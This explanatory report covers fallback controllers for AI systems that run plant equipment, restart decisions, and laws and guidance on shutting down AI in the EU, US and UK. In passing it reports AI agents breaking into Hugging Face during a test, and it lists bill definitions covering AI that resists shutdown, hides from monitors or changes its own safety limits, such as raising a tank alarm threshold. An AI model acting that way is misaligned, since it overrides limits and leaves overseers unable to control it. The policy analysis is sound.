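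The tests also uncovered a separate problem in June 2019, when FAA pilots in a simulator found that a fault in a flight control computer could move the stabiliser in a way that took too long to correct. Boeing then redesigned the software so that two computers check each other. If the authorities had approved the return once Boeing had fixed the known fault, the aircraft would have gone back into service with this weakness. Before carrying passengers again, airlines also had to train their pilots in a simulator, test the sensors on each aircraft and complete a flight in it.

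In 2026, OpenAI restored an internal AI agent with added monitoring. The agent did not control a plant, so no backup controller was needed while it was off. Closer monitoring may be a reasonable basis for restoring such an agent. It would not be enough for an AI that controls a plant, because a safe controller must also be available to take over when the monitor detects a fault.

Boeing also needed approval from outside regulators, who could insist on changes, whereas a company can usually restore an internal tool on its own authority. A water company giving an AI back control of a hospital's water tank is closer to Boeing's position, because the people at risk have no say in the decision.

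### Leaving the AI off

Sometimes the right decision is never to return control, because the engineers can't find the cause, can't verify that the model is clean, or would gain too little from the AI. Suppose the tank's AI saves £30,000 a year on electricity, and the investigation, tests and extra supervision would cost £100,000. Returning control would take more than three years to pay for itself, and another fault could start the process again.

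ENEOS would lose more, because its operators would have to set the valves by hand again, and they make mistakes too when they are tired. A plant in this position could keep some of the benefit by using the AI as an adviser, or it could spend the money on a better conventional controller.

The company should set a deadline for deciding whether to give control back to the AI. If the AI is left switched off but ready for months, staff may be tempted to switch it back on during a busy week when the plant is short of people. If the engineers haven't found the cause by the deadline, they should remove the AI's connection to the valve so that nobody can switch it back on in a hurry.

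## What do laws and official guidance require?

Few laws require the tank's operators to keep a backup for their AI. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on stopping a faulty system, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the most relevant federal document on AI in plants is voluntary, and bills that would let the government order a shutdown were still in committee in late November 2026. Older process safety rules apply to a controller whether or not it uses AI, and on some points they require more.

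### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The tank's AI seems to meet the second part of this definition, since its failure can flood a room full of live electrical equipment.

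However, an explanatory passage in the Act describes such components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. On that reading, an AI that only schedules pumping might fall outside the high-risk rules, even though it can cause the flood. A water company should settle this with its regulator before assuming it is exempt.

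Five articles matter most when an AI goes wrong. They divide responsibilities between the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

- **Article 14** covers human oversight. The people in charge must be able to override the AI's output, and to interrupt the AI with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".
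- **Article 15** requires the AI to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions redundancy as one way to achieve this, which may include backup or fail-safe plans.
- **Article 20** requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately. If the system endangers people, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.
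- **Article 26** requires a deployer to suspend the AI if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people, and to inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the AI's automatic logs for at least six months.
- **Article 73** requires the provider to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the AI in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

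Whether the tank is safe after its AI halts depends on what controls the valve next, but neither Article 14 nor the rest of the Act sets a rule for that. Article 15 suggests a backup but doesn't require one. It also doesn't require a backup to be of a different kind, so a provider might offer a second copy of the same model, which would make the same mistakes.

Article 26 may have more practical effect. A deployer that must suspend a dangerous AI needs another way to run the plant, so a hospital's water supplier could hardly comply without a backup or enough trained operators. A backup also makes Article 73 easier to follow, because the plant can keep running while engineers leave the faulty AI untouched until they have told the authorities.

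For uses such as water supply, these duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. The Act largely exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A plant that installs an AI in early 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet the duties.

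Two other European rules already apply. According to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), manufacturers of digital products have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. An Italian decree has also introduced criminal penalties for certain failures to adopt required safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI. The decree's effect before December 2027 depends on which safeguards count as required.

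### The backup requirement that Montana dropped

An American state came close to requiring a tested backup. Montana's Senate Bill 212 of 2025 is mainly about limiting the government's power to restrict private computing, but it has a section on AI that controls critical infrastructure. An amended draft of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) shows what that section originally demanded of a company using such an AI:

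- It had to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time.
- In a full shutdown, it had to consider the disruption to infrastructure.
- It had to have a policy that included a fallback, review the policy every year and test it, so that it could keep the facility running without the AI.

Montana legislators deleted all three. The law they passed requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised AI framework, and it doesn't require any testing. The company writes the policy after deploying the AI, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

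The amendments also narrowed which AI systems the section covers. It now applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the law doesn't define. Colorado's 2024 AI law used the same term for decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. A company could argue that opening a valve isn't a consequential decision, or that it is a "narrow procedural task", which Montana's law exempts. The original bill would have required the tank's operators to test their backup, but they may have no duty under the final law.

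It is unclear whether any other state has enacted the duties that Montana dropped.

### What agencies and standards advise

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 is closer to what a plant needs. It calls for thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, written instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI, and a way for every process using AI to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

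For the tank, the thresholds could be a 9 m limit and a maximum forecast error, and the fallback could be the backup and the handwheel.

The agencies advise operators to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. Their advice also covers contracts. A plant has the most influence over a supplier before it buys. The agencies say the contract should state when AI features can be switched off and leave that choice to the operator. The supplier should disclose any sign that its AI may give bad advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should also ask whether the product works on site without a constant internet connection.

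All of this is voluntary, and the guidance doesn't specify how separate a fallback must be or how often to test it. According to its section on standards, current international standards for AI mostly suit office computing. NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft and the FDA's advice on automated treatment are more specific about fallback, but they cover few plants.

IEC 61511, an international standard for protection systems in the process industries, was not written for AI, but it has firmer rules on separation. It requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough that it can't compromise the protection system, unless the control system also meets the standard. If the failure of one device could both create a danger and disable the protection against it, the two systems may share that device only after an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable. A single level sensor feeding both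 the tank's AI and its float-switch circuit would be such a device.

IEC 61511 also limits how much a designer may rely on an ordinary control system, however good its record:

- The designer may not assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.
- A separate safeguard built from ordinary control equipment may count as reducing the risk by a factor of 10 at most.

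Suppose the tank's AI is credited with the best figure allowed, one dangerous failure in 11.4 years, and its backup with the full factor of 10. The calculated interval between overflows is then 114 years. If the company wants 10,000 years, the float switch and its valve together may fail no more than about once in 88 demands. A better AI doesn't change this result, because the calculation already uses the best figure allowed, so the company has to improve the protection system or accept more risk.

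The standard isn't law in itself, though safety regulators often treat it as good practice. It also leaves open how to judge a learned model. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI by its influence on a safety function. An AI may perform the function, affect it indirectly, or be so well separated that it has no effect. If the tank's AI can't reach the backup or the float switch, it belongs in the last group. If it shares a network with them, it probably belongs in the second. The report contains no requirements, but the standards bodies have been drafting a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to include them.

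### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill on shutting down powerful AI systems. It would require the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to write binding rules within 90 days of enactment. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

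The bill covers an AI if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A specialised controller like the one at ENEOS would fall far below these limits. The bill would affect a plant mainly as a customer, if the plant used an agent that ran on one of the large commercial models.

When writing the rules, the department would have to consider a graduated set of measures: slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving any operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill requires the department to consider backups but doesn't itself oblige anyone to provide one.

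The department could also issue an emergency order after a "covered incident". This could be unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with an instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitor, or a loss of control. Loss of control includes an AI pursuing an unintended goal by changing safety restrictions without permission. If an agent running on a covered model raised the tank's high-level alarm from 9 m to 9.9 m, that might count as a covered incident.

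As soon as practicable, a company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

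The duty to preserve evidence is sound, but the notice to users could come too late for a plant. The text doesn't require the company to warn the tank's operators before the model stops, and they may have only ten minutes before the tank overflows. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the text explicitly requires considering infrastructure only when the rules are written, not when an order is issued.

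As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). According to the same article, the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill excludes events within structured testing, and that breach began in a test of an unreleased model.

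A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). In September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was hoping for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

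### The British amendments

British politicians have tried to add a similar power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, calls these "last-resort powers".

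Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that, under the proposal, data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. Ministers would give as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge a decision in the High Court. After an incident, a data centre would have to take measures to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before it resumed work, which the American bill does not require.

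Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a similar amendment in the House of Lords in September. The government rejected the idea on 11 September, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

A month later, the government announced that it would explore strengthening the bill to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, and would look at how to report near misses (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). On 19 October it tabled an amendment of its own. The amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with further rules to follow after consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Near-miss reports could be valuable for plants because they might show how often a backup has to step in when an AI fails.

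### Rules on restarting

The department could presumably withdraw an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act, but the bill doesn't specify what a company must show first. The 48-hour limit on asking for reconsideration would pass long before most companies could finish a repair.

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. For AI in infrastructure, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial, so some retraining may need no new assessment. Article 26 covers the suspension of an AI by its deployer but sets no test for when the deployer may switch it back on.

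US law on hazardous chemicals regulates restarts, whatever kind of controller the plant uses. The process safety rule from OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, covers plants that hold more than specified amounts of dangerous substances. These plants must have a written procedure for managing changes to technology and equipment. After a significant modification, they must also carry out a safety review before putting the chemicals back in, to confirm that the procedures are adequate and the staff have finished their training. Retraining an AI controller would probably count as a change in technology.

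The rule doesn't cover a water tank, and it doesn't guarantee a safe restart where it does apply. It had been in force for more than a decade before the fatal restarts at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and Bayer's pesticide unit in 2008.

The requirements compare as follows:

| Stage | Binding law | Bills and proposed amendments | Voluntary guidance and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | EU Articles 14 and 26: people can halt the AI, and deployers suspend a dangerous one (from December 2027) | AI Kill Switch Act: large AI companies can stop their models. Sobel: ministers can shut down data centres | CISA: thresholds for returning to non-AI control |
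| Backup | EU Article 15: resilience, possibly through a backup (from December 2027). Montana: a risk policy only | AI Kill Switch Act: the department considers requiring transfer to a backup or earlier version | CISA: fallback to conventional or manual control. IEC 61511: protection separate from control |
| Evidence | EU Articles 26 and 73: logs, incident reports and limits on altering the AI (once the high-risk duties apply) | AI Kill Switch Act: weights and telemetry preserved after an order, incidents reported within 15 days | CISA: logs of inputs and outputs |
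| Repair | EU Article 20: the provider corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls the AI (from December 2027) | Sobel: measures to reduce the risk after an incident | CISA: a known good state, and restoration from a backup copy |
| Restart | EU: new assessment after a substantial modification (from December 2027). OSHA: safety review at covered chemical plants (in force) | Sobel: risk reduction and monitoring before resuming. AI Kill Switch Act: no test | CISA: tests outside the plant before tests inside it |

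The EU dates in the table are those for infrastructure.

### Should governments be able to order a shutdown?

Supporters of the American bill argue that companies currently have no legal duty to keep a working means of stopping their most powerful models, and they want the government to have a clear legal route to intervene. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the Commerce Department had to make awkward use of an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models. If officials will intervene in an emergency anyway, it is better for them to do so under a law with defined steps, an audit and an appeal. Clement-Jones similarly says that Britain's security services and regulators have no quick legal way to compel a shutdown.

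The British government argues that blocking a model in the UK wouldn't stop anyone from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* quotes him as saying that a national off switch would "do little to protect you" from powerful AI built in America. This objection is serious if the danger is an AI that can attack from abroad. It is much weaker for a faulty plant controller, because such a controller can do harm only through its connection to the equipment, which the operator can cut locally.

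In America, President Trump has objected to strong regulation on economic grounds, writing that it would drive the leading companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Lieu's bill would require companies to keep a means of shutdown, but this seems unlikely to bankrupt them, since it applies only to those that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A long shutdown order could cost a company and its customers far more.

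For plants, the hardest objection to a government shutdown order is the harm to customers. If 200 water companies use agents built on one commercial model and the government orders that model to stop, all 200 lose their AI at once, perhaps because of something an agent did in a bank. A foreign order might also cut off a British utility from an American model without any British minister being involved. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that people in the industry raised the related problem of dependence on foreign technology when they responded to the Lords amendment.

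A power to order shutdowns is therefore much safer if plants must also be able to run without the AI. Officials can act early if they know that water and power will keep flowing; otherwise they may hesitate until the damage is worse. Montana's deleted section would have required this, but it would have been costly because even small utilities would have had to maintain and test a fallback. A narrower rule could cover only plants where an AI sets valves, doses or setpoints and where losing it could hurt someone. A plant as simple as the tank would need a second sensor, a relay and a monthly test to comply.
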